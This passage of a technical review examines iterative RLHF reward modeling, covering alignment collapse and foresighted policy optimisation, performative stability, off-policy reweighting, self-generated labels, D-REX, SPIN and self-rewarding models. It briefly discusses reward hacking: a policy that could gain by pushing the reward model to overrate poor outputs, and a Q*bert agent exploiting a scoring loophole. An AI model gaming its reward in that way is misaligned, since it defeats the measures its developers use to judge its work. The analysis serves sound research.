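They also tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final parameters. This steadily improved the average gold score, although runs that had strongly overoptimised did not recover. The method benefited from the larger reward models, and they suspect that with more rounds it could match restarting.

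Their paper also states that the final round consistently outperforms earlier ones for all algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with the continued policy, whose average gold score stayed at or below zero in its last two rounds, while the first round reached positive scores before it collapsed. The claim might still hold for scores at the end of each round, but the paper describes the continued policy as degrading further. It is safer to apply the claim only to the other two starting points.

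So the most reliable variant starts every round from the same model, as ReST-EM does, rather than from the previous policy, and only the data carry over. Each new policy benefits from a better reward model but has to relearn what earlier policies had learned. The experiment is also small by current standards, and its single gold model supplies more consistent labels than a crowd of people would.

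### An accurate reward model that misleads

Retraining can also fail when the reward model scores the current policy's outputs correctly. Suppose a policy controls only the length of an answer, y pages, and the true reward is y(4 − y), which is highest at two pages. The reward model can represent only a fixed reward per page, r̂(y) = wy. After every small policy update, the developer retrains the reward model on answers of the current length, which gives w = 4 − y.

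This reward model always scores the current answer correctly. But w stays positive until the answer reaches four pages, so the policy keeps making the answer longer. If the answer starts at one page, true reward rises from 3 to 4 and then falls to 0 at four pages, where w is zero and the policy stops. Without retraining, w would stay at 3 and the answer would grow without limit. Retraining therefore limits the damage but doesn't keep the policy at the best length.

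Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace such failures to a term that ordinary training leaves out. They call the failure *alignment collapse*, and they model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's response into account. The policy, with parameters θ, leads. The reward model follows by fitting its parameters φ to labels on the policy's outputs, which gives φ*(θ). If Ĵ(θ, φ) is expected proxy reward minus the KL penalty, the leader's objective is F(θ) = Ĵ(θ, φ*(θ)), and its slope has two parts:

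$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \hat J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \hat J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *parameter-steering* term, measures how a change in today's outputs will change the retrained scores. In the page example, the ordinary part is w = 4 − y. Each extra page also lowers the retrained w by 1, which lowers the total score by y, so the steering part is −y. The full slope is 4 − 2y, which reaches zero at the best length of two pages. An optimiser that follows only the ordinary part continues to four pages, where 4 − y reaches zero.

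To calculate dφ*/dθ, Gauthier and colleagues use the fact that the reward model's training loss L has zero slope at φ*. The slope must remain zero as θ changes, so

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi\,\partial \theta}$$

This step requires a single best fit that moves smoothly as the policy changes. Gauthier and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that L is *strongly convex* in φ, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Large neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption. The small network in their check didn't either. At each of the 81 points they examined, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction.

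#### When the reward model lacks capacity

The steering term matters most when the reward model can't represent the true reward. If the model in the page example also had a term in y², labels on a few different lengths would determine y(4 − y) exactly. Later changes in the policy would then not change the fit, so the steering term would be zero and ordinary training would stop at two pages.

Gauthier and colleagues tested this with a narrow reward peak in a ten-dimensional space and a reward model with two layers of 32 units. Ordinary training first approached the peak and then drifted away from it. Widening both layers to 256 units largely removed the problem. Keeping every past label also largely removed it, letting the small network come close to the peak. Enlarging the small network's store of recent examples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help.

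That result agrees with Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which pooling had an advantage, but pooled data help only a model that can fit them. In the page example, a straight line fitted to all past lengths would push the answer beyond four pages, because the earlier, shorter answers would keep w positive.

#### Putting the missing term back

Gauthier and colleagues' correction, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to each output's score. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they keep only an output's effect on its own future score. For a reward model trained on squared error, this gives

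$$-\big(\hat r(y) - r(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi \hat r(y)\big\|^2$$

The correction lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises the scores of underrated ones. It is larger for outputs whose scores would change more with further training.

This simplification also changes what the policy is rewarded for. The exact term favours outputs whose labels will raise the policy's scores after retraining. In the page example that leads to the best length, but in general a policy could gain by getting the reward model to score poor outputs higher. Gauthier and colleagues describe the full objective as naturally self-correcting, but note that it gives a bonus to samples that push the reward model towards overestimating them. The simplified version multiplies the error by a vector's squared length, which can't be negative, so the correction never favours an overrated output.

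The formula still requires the true reward, so a second version estimates the error from two consecutive reward models. It assumes that if training has just lowered an output's score, the score was probably too high. For pairwise comparisons, it uses the change in the difference between the two outputs' scores, so that arbitrary constants added to the scores cancel. In the language-model test below, this estimate had the same sign as the real error about 93% of the time.

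That test trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 steps. At each step, the model generated eight short responses to a prompt and trained on the highest-scoring one. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preference labels, which updated only the last layer of the reward model. Qwen3.5-9B, another language model, then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

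| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with known preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| FPO with estimated errors against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with known preferences against FPO with estimated errors | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The first version consults the source of the labels about all eight candidates before it selects one. Ordinary training doesn't, so some of the 63% may reflect extra information rather than foresight. Only the second version is one a developer could use, and its lead is small. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run, and the test can't account for differences between runs.

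The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary training collapsed, either, because it compares trained models with each other and not with the original Llama. The "true" reward was also the probability the frozen Llama model assigned to a response, whereas Qwen rated truthfulness. The language-model results therefore support the correction more than they support the diagnosis. The small simulated tasks give better evidence for the diagnosis.

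### When repeated retraining settles

The theory of *performative prediction* covers models that change the data on which developers later retrain them, as a traffic forecast does when drivers avoid the predicted jam. Wolf and colleagues apply it to retrained reward models. Let D(φ) be the distribution of prompts and responses from a policy trained against reward model φ, and let ℓ(z; φ) be the reward model's loss on an example z. Retraining then gives

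$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; E_{z \sim D(\phi_t)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big]$$

A reward model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same reward model.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) showed that repeated retraining can lead to a unique stable point, and a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), sets out the conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, with a minimum curvature m. It must also be smooth, so that its slope changes at a rate of at most L as the data or the parameters change. Finally, the data must not respond too strongly. If a change of one unit in φ moves the distribution by at most s, retraining converges whenever

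$$s < \frac{m}{L}$$

A one-parameter example shows why retraining converges only if the data respond weakly to the deployed model. Suppose deploying φ produces data with an average of 1 + sφ, and retraining sets the new φ to this average. Half the squared error has m = L = 1, so the condition is s < 1. With s = 0.5, starting from 0, φ goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. With s = 1.2, each retraining moves φ further from its stable value. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that once s reaches m/L, repeated gradient descent can also fail to converge, whatever step sizes are used.

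Wolf and colleagues point out that a language-model loop generally fails this condition, because a small change in the scores can cause a large change in the policy. At the exact optimum of a KL-regularised objective, raising one output's score by δ multiplies its odds by exp(δ/β). They set β to 0.0001, so an increase of 0.001 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Their 6,000 training steps may not have reached that optimum. A stronger KL penalty, meaning a larger β, would make the policy less sensitive to the scores and the loop more likely to settle.

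Data from outside the loop also help. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyses the case where the deployed model influences only part of the data. If a share α stays outside its influence, the condition relaxes to (1 − α)s < m/L. In the one-parameter example with s = 1.2, drawing half the data from a fixed source with an average of 1 would restore convergence, this time to 2.5. If the outside data change over time, however, the stable point moves with them.

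*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) warns that some loops have no stable point when the data respond in jumps, which often happens when decisions depend on a threshold. For example, suppose a policy always produces whichever of B and C scores higher. The reward model learns only from the newest outputs, scores them correctly (2 for B, 4 for C), and gives a 5 to anything it hasn't just seen. Each retraining then makes the other output score higher, so the policy alternates between B and C forever. Training the reward model on the labels for both outputs would keep the policy at C.

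#### Stable points with poor results

Convergence wouldn't guarantee a good result either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst available model, measured by its loss on the data it produces. For example, if the loss is φ²/2 − φz and deploying φ produces z = 0.75φ, each retraining multiplies φ by 0.75, so φ approaches 0. But the deployed model's loss on its own data is φ²/2 − 0.75φ² = −φ²/4, which is highest at φ = 0. Each retraining lowers the loss on the existing data, but the retrained model then produces new data on which its loss is higher than the previous model's loss on its own data.

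The danger is smaller when the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* cites an earlier result that the distance between the stable and best models is at most proportional to s, the strength of that response. In the paper's example, the stable model is no longer the worst one when s is below m/2L.

A reward model's loss, though, measures only how well the model predicts labels on the policy's outputs, so even the lowest possible loss is weak evidence of the policy's true reward. The four-page answer earns no true reward, and the policy that has lost C earns half of what it could, yet in both cases the reward model is accurate on the policy's current outputs. Wolf and colleagues note that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised on its own data, but the policy could still have stopped improving.

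### Reweighting old comparisons

Fresh labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the old ones. Each comparison gets a weight that reflects how much more probable its two responses have become:

$$\text{weight}(y, y') = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,\pi_t(y')}{\pi_0(y)\,\pi_0(y')}$$

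With these weights, the average loss on the old comparisons equals the expected loss on comparisons of the current policy's outputs, as long as the original policy could have produced those outputs. The method is most useful when the reward model can't fit the true reward everywhere, because it shifts the best fit towards accuracy on the current policy's outputs.

Reweighting existing comparisons can't provide evidence about responses that the original policy almost never wrote. In Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee grows with the square of the largest weight. If the new policy makes each of 50 tokens in a response 10% more probable, the whole response becomes about 117 times as probable. A pair of such responses gets a weight equal to the product of their ratios, which is nearly 14,000.

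In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 14,000 into about 1.01. This made the correction mild, though responses that had become extremely improbable still lost some influence (a ratio of e^−200 becomes 0.82). Each time they retrained the reward model, they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original.

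The complete method, with three stages of training, raised a one-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate on summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the summaries against reference texts. Larger models also improved in single runs, from 47.3% to 75.4% at 2.8 billion parameters and from 64.9% to 79.8% at 6.9 billion. But on a chatbot task, the third stage lowered the one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 25.3% to 24.5%.

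Ackermann and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, with one seed each:

| Method | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% |
| Complete method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Complete method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone produced about two thirds of the three-stage method's gain. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the three-stage method did. Because results varied by a few points between seeds in the main experiment, these runs can't establish how much the reweighting contributed.

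Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that corrected reward models lead to the best policy, and in the page example they would not. With enough old answers of every length, reweighting would produce w = 4 − y, and ordinary training would still end at four pages.

### Labels from the loop itself

SAVE, a method from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), adds new labels to the reward model's training data, taking them from the reward model's own scores rather than from people or an outside judge. A second output of the reward model, the *value anchor*, predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses well above the anchor as good and those well below it as bad, and discards the rest. Training then moves the good responses' scores further above the anchor and the bad ones' further below. Over time, SAVE also keeps responses closer to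 the anchor.

These labels can't directly contradict the scores that produced them. In the four-output example, D's score of 8 is far above the average, so SAVE would label D as good and raise its score further. Any improvement has to come from generalisation, for instance if learning to separate clear cases more sharply also helps the model order unclear ones.

Wang and colleagues argue that the policy's outputs are useful training data because maximising reward leads the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Their proof assumes that each policy update increases the reward model's squared error on the policy's outputs. But finding such outputs helps only if the errors can be detected, and SAVE adds no outside evidence for detecting them.

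The measured gains are modest. A three-billion-parameter reward model, already strong from earlier training on preference data, improved its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3% when trained on responses from a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy that was also being updated. Accuracy still reached 76.5% with the policy frozen, and 76.4% with further training on an existing preference dataset instead. Updating the policy therefore accounts for less than one point of the gain.

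When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned anchor with the actual average score of each group of responses, accuracy fell by almost nine points to 68.6%, a loss far larger than SAVE's gain. The learned anchor is trained to match that same average, so their theory doesn't explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues also used the improved reward model to train a fresh copy of the Qwen policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, the untrained policy had a win rate of 31.9%. Training against the original reward model lowered this to 30.2%, and training against the improved one raised it to 33.9%. GPT-4.1-mini judged these comparisons, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human raters would provide stronger evidence.

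## Rankings assumed rather than judged

SAVE takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. Other methods rank outputs without scoring them, based on how they were produced. They may rank a clean run above the same run with random moves added, an expert's work above an imitator's, or a later version of a policy above an earlier one. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are only as accurate as the assumed order.

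We can work out what a reward model learns from them. Suppose that every winner comes from a distribution p and every loser from a distribution q. For a pair y and y′, the odds that y is the winner are p(y)q(y′) to p(y′)q(y). The Bradley-Terry formula gives odds of exp(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)), so the best fit is

$$\hat r(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The reward model therefore scores an output by how much more common it is among winners than among losers. The formula doesn't include true reward, so the scores reflect it only if p produces better outputs more often than q does.

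### Noise in place of a judge

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted to outperform a mediocre demonstrator, which plain imitation rarely does. Their method, D-REX, has five steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator by training a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
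3. Label every run with less noise as better than every run with more.
4. Fit a reward model that scores individual states, so that the runs' total scores reproduce these labels under the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. Train a new policy on this fixed reward model by reinforcement learning.

If a cloned robot runs forward at low noise and stumbles in place at high noise, the reward model can learn that forward motion is good. It may then give even higher scores to running faster than the demonstrator did, so the new policy can outperform the demonstrator.

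Brown and colleagues prove that the new policy beats the demonstrator if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrator}) \;>\; \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy π*, and the right side is an upper limit on the new policy's shortfall. The term e_max is the reward model's largest error in any state, and ε_Φ measures how much the new policy's visits to states differ from the best policy's. A weak demonstrator is therefore easier to beat. If γ is 0.99 and the demonstrator earns 50 where the best policy earns 100, the guarantee requires an error below 0.25 in every state, even when ε_Φ is zero. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because both sides depend on the unknown best policy.

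The experiments used demonstrations from partly trained agents, one run for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. The table shows true rewards for five of them.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 |
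| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −10 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Brown and colleagues trained three policies per task and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward could not pick out that policy. The Q\*bert policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. On Pong, D-REX did worse than the behavior-cloned policy that generated its training data.

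### When noise does not lower performance evenly

To justify ranking by noise, Brown and colleagues count mistakes. Suppose there are |A| possible actions, and the clone chooses the best one with probability β in every state. With noise ε, the probability of a mistake is

$$(1-\beta)(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}$$

The probability of a mistake rises with the noise level ε at a rate of β − 1/|A|, so noise adds mistakes whenever the clone is better than random choice. A clone stuck against a wall is no better than random choice. Random moves may free it, and the labels would then rank staying stuck above getting free.

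Counting mistakes also ignores how much each one reduces the reward. Suppose a task takes 100 moves, gives a reward only on completion, and ends at the first wrong move. If half of all random moves are wrong, an otherwise perfect clone succeeds 8% of the time at 5% noise and 0.6% of the time at 10% noise. Brown and colleagues used 20 evenly spaced noise levels for their robots, from 0% to 95%. On this task, the 18 levels from 10% up would almost always fail, so 153 of the 190 pairs of levels would compare two failures. The reward model can fit the rankings of those pairs only by detecting the noise itself, for instance as jerky movement, and a policy trained on its scores might learn to move smoothly without finishing.

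Brown and colleagues found that performance fell almost steadily with noise on their tasks. But *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) reports that the correlation between D-REX's learned reward and the true reward ranged from 0.62 on a four-legged robot to 0.85 on HalfCheetah. The paper's own method estimates how performance falls with noise on each task, and it recovered more accurate rewards than D-REX. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) adds that a robot walking backwards earns less reward than a noisy one, so adding noise alone doesn't produce some of the worst behaviour.

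### Experts above the current policy

D-REX makes its ranking once. Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, make a new one in every round by placing an expert's behaviour above the current policy's. They treat training as a game between a reward function and a policy. The reward function learns to output k in states the expert visits and 0 in states the policy visits, and the policy then trains on that reward. With squared error, the best fit is

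$$R(s) = k\,\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_E(s) + \rho_\pi(s)}$$

where ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) are how often the expert and the policy visit state s. Once the two visit every state equally often, the reward is k/2 everywhere and the policy has no reason to change. The game therefore aims at the expert's behaviour and stops there.

Sikchi and colleagues limit the remaining gap:

$$|J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi)| \;\le\; \frac{4R_E}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_\pi + 4R_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon_r}}{k}}$$

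Here R_E is the largest true reward in one step, R_max is the largest reward the learned function can give, and ε_π and ε_r are the errors in training the policy and the reward function. No policy can differ from the expert by more than R_E/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the square root is below 1/4. If k and R_max are both 1 and the policy is trained perfectly, this requires ε_r to be below about 0.00024.

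Sikchi and colleagues generate intermediate rankings automatically to give the policy a smoother reward to follow. They average a policy run with an expert run, step by step, and a blend that is three-quarters expert gets a target of 0.75k. This order is certain to be right only if the true reward is linear in the observations. For example, if the policy drives past a tree on the left and the expert passes it on the right, the average of the two routes hits the tree but still ranks above the policy's safe route.

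With a single expert run, two versions of the method reached between 87% and 101% of expert performance on five simulated robots. On the hardest of these, a humanoid, they reached 97% and 94%, while the best rival reached 78%. The method succeeded at opening a door and turning a pen with a robotic hand only after the researchers supplemented the automatic rankings with rankings of ten runs based on the true reward.

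Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, apply the same idea to text. In each round of their method, SPIN, the model answers prompts from an existing dataset, and a DPO-like loss ranks the dataset's answers above the model's. If training is exact,

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

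With λ = 1 the model matches the data in one round, and a larger λ gives smaller steps. Suppose people decline dinner invitations with replies that are 20% curt, 50% polite and 30% warm, for an average reward of 2.4. With λ = 2, the assistant that started at 60/30/10 improves from 1.6 to 2.0 in one round and then approaches 2.4. Always replying warmly would earn 4, but SPIN cannot reach that because it treats even a curt human reply as the winner. If the human replies averaged only 1.3, SPIN would lower the assistant's average to 1.3.

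Expected reward can fall at first even when a model trains on data better than its own answers. Suppose 89.9% of a model's answers are in its own style and earn 3, 0.1% are in a human style and earn 4, and 10% are useless and earn 0. In the human data, the first two shares are swapped. With λ = 2, each answer's new probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its old probability and its probability in the data. Only the useless answers are common in both, so their share rises from 10% to 63% in the first round, and expected reward drops from 2.70 to 1.31. It then recovers to 2.50 and 3.17 in the next two rounds and approaches 3.60, the average reward of the human data.

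Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the dataset that SPIN used. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1.04 together. Training for longer in the first round did not match the gain from a second round, so fresh answers from the improved model helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human dataset limits performance. In this experiment, though, the "human" answers came from a dataset generated with OpenAI's models, so SPIN was training one language model to match the outputs of others.

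### Later versions above earlier ones

Another shortcut is to rank a policy's later outputs above its earlier ones, which assumes the monotonic improvement that the loop is meant to produce. If outputs from π_{t+1} are labeled winners and outputs from π_t losers, the reward model learns log(π_{t+1}/π_t). Under exact reweighting, this is the logarithm of the last round's weights, plus a constant. The labels therefore add no information beyond those weights, and the new reward model overrates any output that the weights overrated.

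One unlucky round is enough to start a decline. Suppose a policy produces B (reward 2) and C (reward 4) equally often. A batch of 20 outputs contains at least 12 Bs about a quarter of the time. A policy that fits a batch with exactly 12 produces B 60% of the time, and its expected reward falls from 3.0 to 2.8. If the developer now labels the new policy's outputs as better than the old policy's, the reward model gives B a higher score than C. Weighting outputs by the exponentials of these scores multiplies the odds of B by 1.5 in the next round, which lowers expected reward to 2.62. The next set of labels favours B just as strongly, so expected reward keeps falling, to 2.46 and then 2.33, while the developer labels each new policy's outputs as an improvement.

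Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences*, compare only policy versions that are far apart in training, and report a proof that such pairs are ranked correctly. A wide gap makes a brief dip in performance less likely to reverse the order. But the versions come from adversarial imitation learning, in which a reward function learns to distinguish an expert's behavior from the policy's, as in the ranking game, so the expert's demonstrations supply outside evidence throughout.

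When a loop follows a faulty proxy, wide gaps between rounds can make the labels less accurate. In the example with the overrated output D, true reward peaks in round 2. The later policy is better in five of the 15 possible pairs from rounds 0 to 5, but in only one of the six pairs at least three rounds apart.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) checks the ranking assumed from training order. It pairs losing answers from the original model with winning answers from a newly trained one, and keeps a pair only if the current model scores the winner higher.

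Some research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, also relies on training order. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), an observer watches an agent's successive policies and looks for the reward that explains the changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes that the observer knows the agent's learning rate and that this rate is small. These agents learn from the reward the observer wants to find. A policy in a reward-ranked loop learns from the proxy, so the same inference would recover the proxy.

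### Updates guided by an expert's values

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, use an assumed order to evaluate reward models, not to train a policy for deployment. (They are not the group behind SAVE.) They generate a series of policies running from poor to expert and check whether a candidate reward model ranks them in that order. They measure this with the policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC), a rank correlation averaged over starting states. It is 1 when the reward model's order matches the assumed order and −1 when it is the reverse.

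The series starts with a policy cloned from the rejected runs in a preference dataset. Each update multiplies the probability of an action by exp(Q_E(s, a)/α), where α controls the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Q_E(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. Wang and colleagues claim that every exact update raises the policy's true value from every state, assuming that the expert is optimal and Q_E is exact.

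With the policy's own Q in place of the expert's, this would follow from the performance difference lemma. With Q_E it can fail even when both assumptions hold, because the policy will not act like the expert afterwards. Suppose an agent can take a payment of 0.5 or continue to a second choice, where the right move pays 1 and the wrong one nothing. The expert continues and makes the right move. The policy continues half the time and then makes the right move only 1% of the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, the updates give:

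| Updates | Continues | Right move | Value if the expert took over | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.255 |
| 1 | 62% | 3% | 0.81 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 73% | 7% | 0.87 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 82% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 88% | 36% | 0.94 | 0.373 |
| 5 | 92% | 60% | 0.96 | 0.592 |

The policy learns to continue before it has learned what to do next, so its true value falls for two updates. It eventually approaches the expert, but the series is not in order of true value. Wang and colleagues choose policies at roughly even intervals of the value in the fourth column. A series of five would then consist of the policies after 0, 1, 2 and 4 updates and one close to the expert. From this starting state, even the true reward would have a rank correlation of only 0.6 with the assumed order.

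Demonstrations can't generally supply an exact Q_E either. The expert in this example would behave the same way if the immediate payment were 0.9, so the value of taking the payment can't be inferred from its behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poor estimates from limited data undermine their guarantee, but even unlimited demonstrations would leave this value unknown.

In their experiments, the order was nevertheless mostly right. They also built series from noise, as in D-REX, and from successive versions of a policy in adversarial imitation learning. The PPAC of the true reward shows how well each assumed order matched the policies' measured true values:

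| Source of the order | DoorKey | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing noise | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Training order in adversarial imitation | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Updates guided by the expert's values | 0.98 | 0.99 |

DoorKey is a grid game in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Each DoorKey series had five policies, so swapping two neighbouring policies lowers the correlation by 0.1. The noise-based order was wrong by the equivalent of nearly two such swaps. The experts in both tasks were agents trained on the true reward until they performed well, which suits a method that assumes an optimal expert.

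A reward model that gave the same reward at every step scored −0.94 on DoorKey, probably because better policies finish sooner and collect the reward fewer times. Adding a large enough constant to the true reward should therefore reverse its ranking of policies too. PPAC is unaffected by added constants only when all runs last equally long, although Wang and colleagues claim it is unaffected in general.

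## Policies that judge their own outputs

Ranking outputs by noise or training order works only if the assumed order is right. A developer without an outside judge can also take the ranking from the policy itself, in one of three ways:

- The policy reads each output and grades it in words, for instance with a mark out of five.
- The policy answers the same question many times, and a program rewards every answer that matches the most common one.
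- A program rewards the outputs that the policy was most confident about, going by the probabilities it gave to its own words.

Unlike retraining a reward model on outside labels, having a policy judge its own outputs adds no evidence about the true reward. It can still help, because a single sample doesn't always reflect everything the policy has learned.

### What a policy's own judgements can contain

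Grading in words is most informative when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the number puzzle Countdown, a model might rarely make 24 from 3, 5 and 9 but easily confirm that 3 × 5 + 9 works. A grader can also give the highest score to an output that the policy rarely writes. But the grader shares the policy's factual errors, so a policy that has learned a false date will mark that date as correct.

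A majority vote is informative when correct samples agree and mistakes are spread across different answers. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. A vote over many samples will almost always find the correct answer. If the policy always made the same mistake, it would give that wrong answer 60% of the time, and the wrong answer would win. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use the term "positive generation-verification gap" for cases where the voted answer is right more often than a single sample. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it can't choose between replies to a dinner invitation.

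Confidence is informative when the outputs to which a policy assigns higher probability are also more often right. But probability also favours short answers, because each extra word can only lower the probability of the whole text, and a phrase may be probable merely because it is common or because the policy has just used it.

### Grading in words

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version of the idea in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on human-written answers and examples of grading. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five against written criteria. They then trained it with DPO on pairs of high- and low-graded answers, and the resulting model wrote and graded the next set. They count three iterations, but the first was the initial fine-tuning, so only two used the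 model's own grades.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The answers also more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so these figures probably overstate the improvement in quality.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) cites this experiment as one of several in which performance improved early and then levelled off. The win rates do not show levelling off, since the two gains were nearly equal (5.4 and 5.1 points), and two rounds are too few to reveal a plateau. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan et al., 2024) does report rapid saturation, and attributes it to training that improves the model's answers but not its judging. The proposed remedy is to have the model also grade its own judgments.

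Models that grade their own outputs also favor familiar text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that language models give higher grades than people do to text the models find probable, even if they didn't write it. A model's written grade of its own output therefore partly reflects how probable it finds that output.

### Rewarding confidence directly

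Fu and colleagues set out to explain why self-rewarding works. In their analysis, the log-probability of an output takes the place of a grade:

$$\hat r_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y)$$

In each round, the policy writes two outputs for each of n prompts, and a loss similar to DPO's fits the next policy to the differences in their rewards. If the fit is exact, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}}{Z_t}$$

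where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty and Z_t makes the probabilities sum to one. (The paper prints the coefficient as 1/β in the objective, but its loss and its theorem correspond to β.) With β = 1, a round squares every probability and rescales the results. Probable outputs gain at the expense of improbable ones, and their order never changes.

To measure how far this process has to go, Fu and colleagues define the *policy condition number*

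$$\kappa_t = E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

where y*_t(x) is the policy's own most probable output for prompt x. A policy that always gives the same output to a prompt has a condition number of 1, and one that chooses evenly among M outputs has a condition number of M. The number can be enormous for long texts. If a policy's favourite output has 100 tokens and none of them has a probability above 90%, κ is at least 38,000.

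#### What one round can guarantee

Their first theorem gives a limit on what any self-rewarding algorithm can do in one round. A round fails on a prompt if the new policy gives its favourite output a probability of at most one half. Fu and colleagues construct a hard case in which, apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts with failures is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

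where |Π| is the number of policies that the model class can represent. When κ₀ is about as large as n, a single round therefore cannot reliably make the policy confident.

The threshold of one half matters for *greedy decoding*, which builds a text by always taking the most probable next token. If an output has more than half the probability, each of its tokens is more probable than all the alternatives combined, so greedy decoding produces it. Below one half, greedy decoding can miss the most probable output, because the most probable first token can lead to a less probable text.

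#### What further rounds add

The main theorem covers T rounds. It assumes that the model class contains the best policy for the KL-regularised objective, and with high probability it gives

$$F_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{where}\quad A = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}} \quad\text{and}\quad B_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}$$

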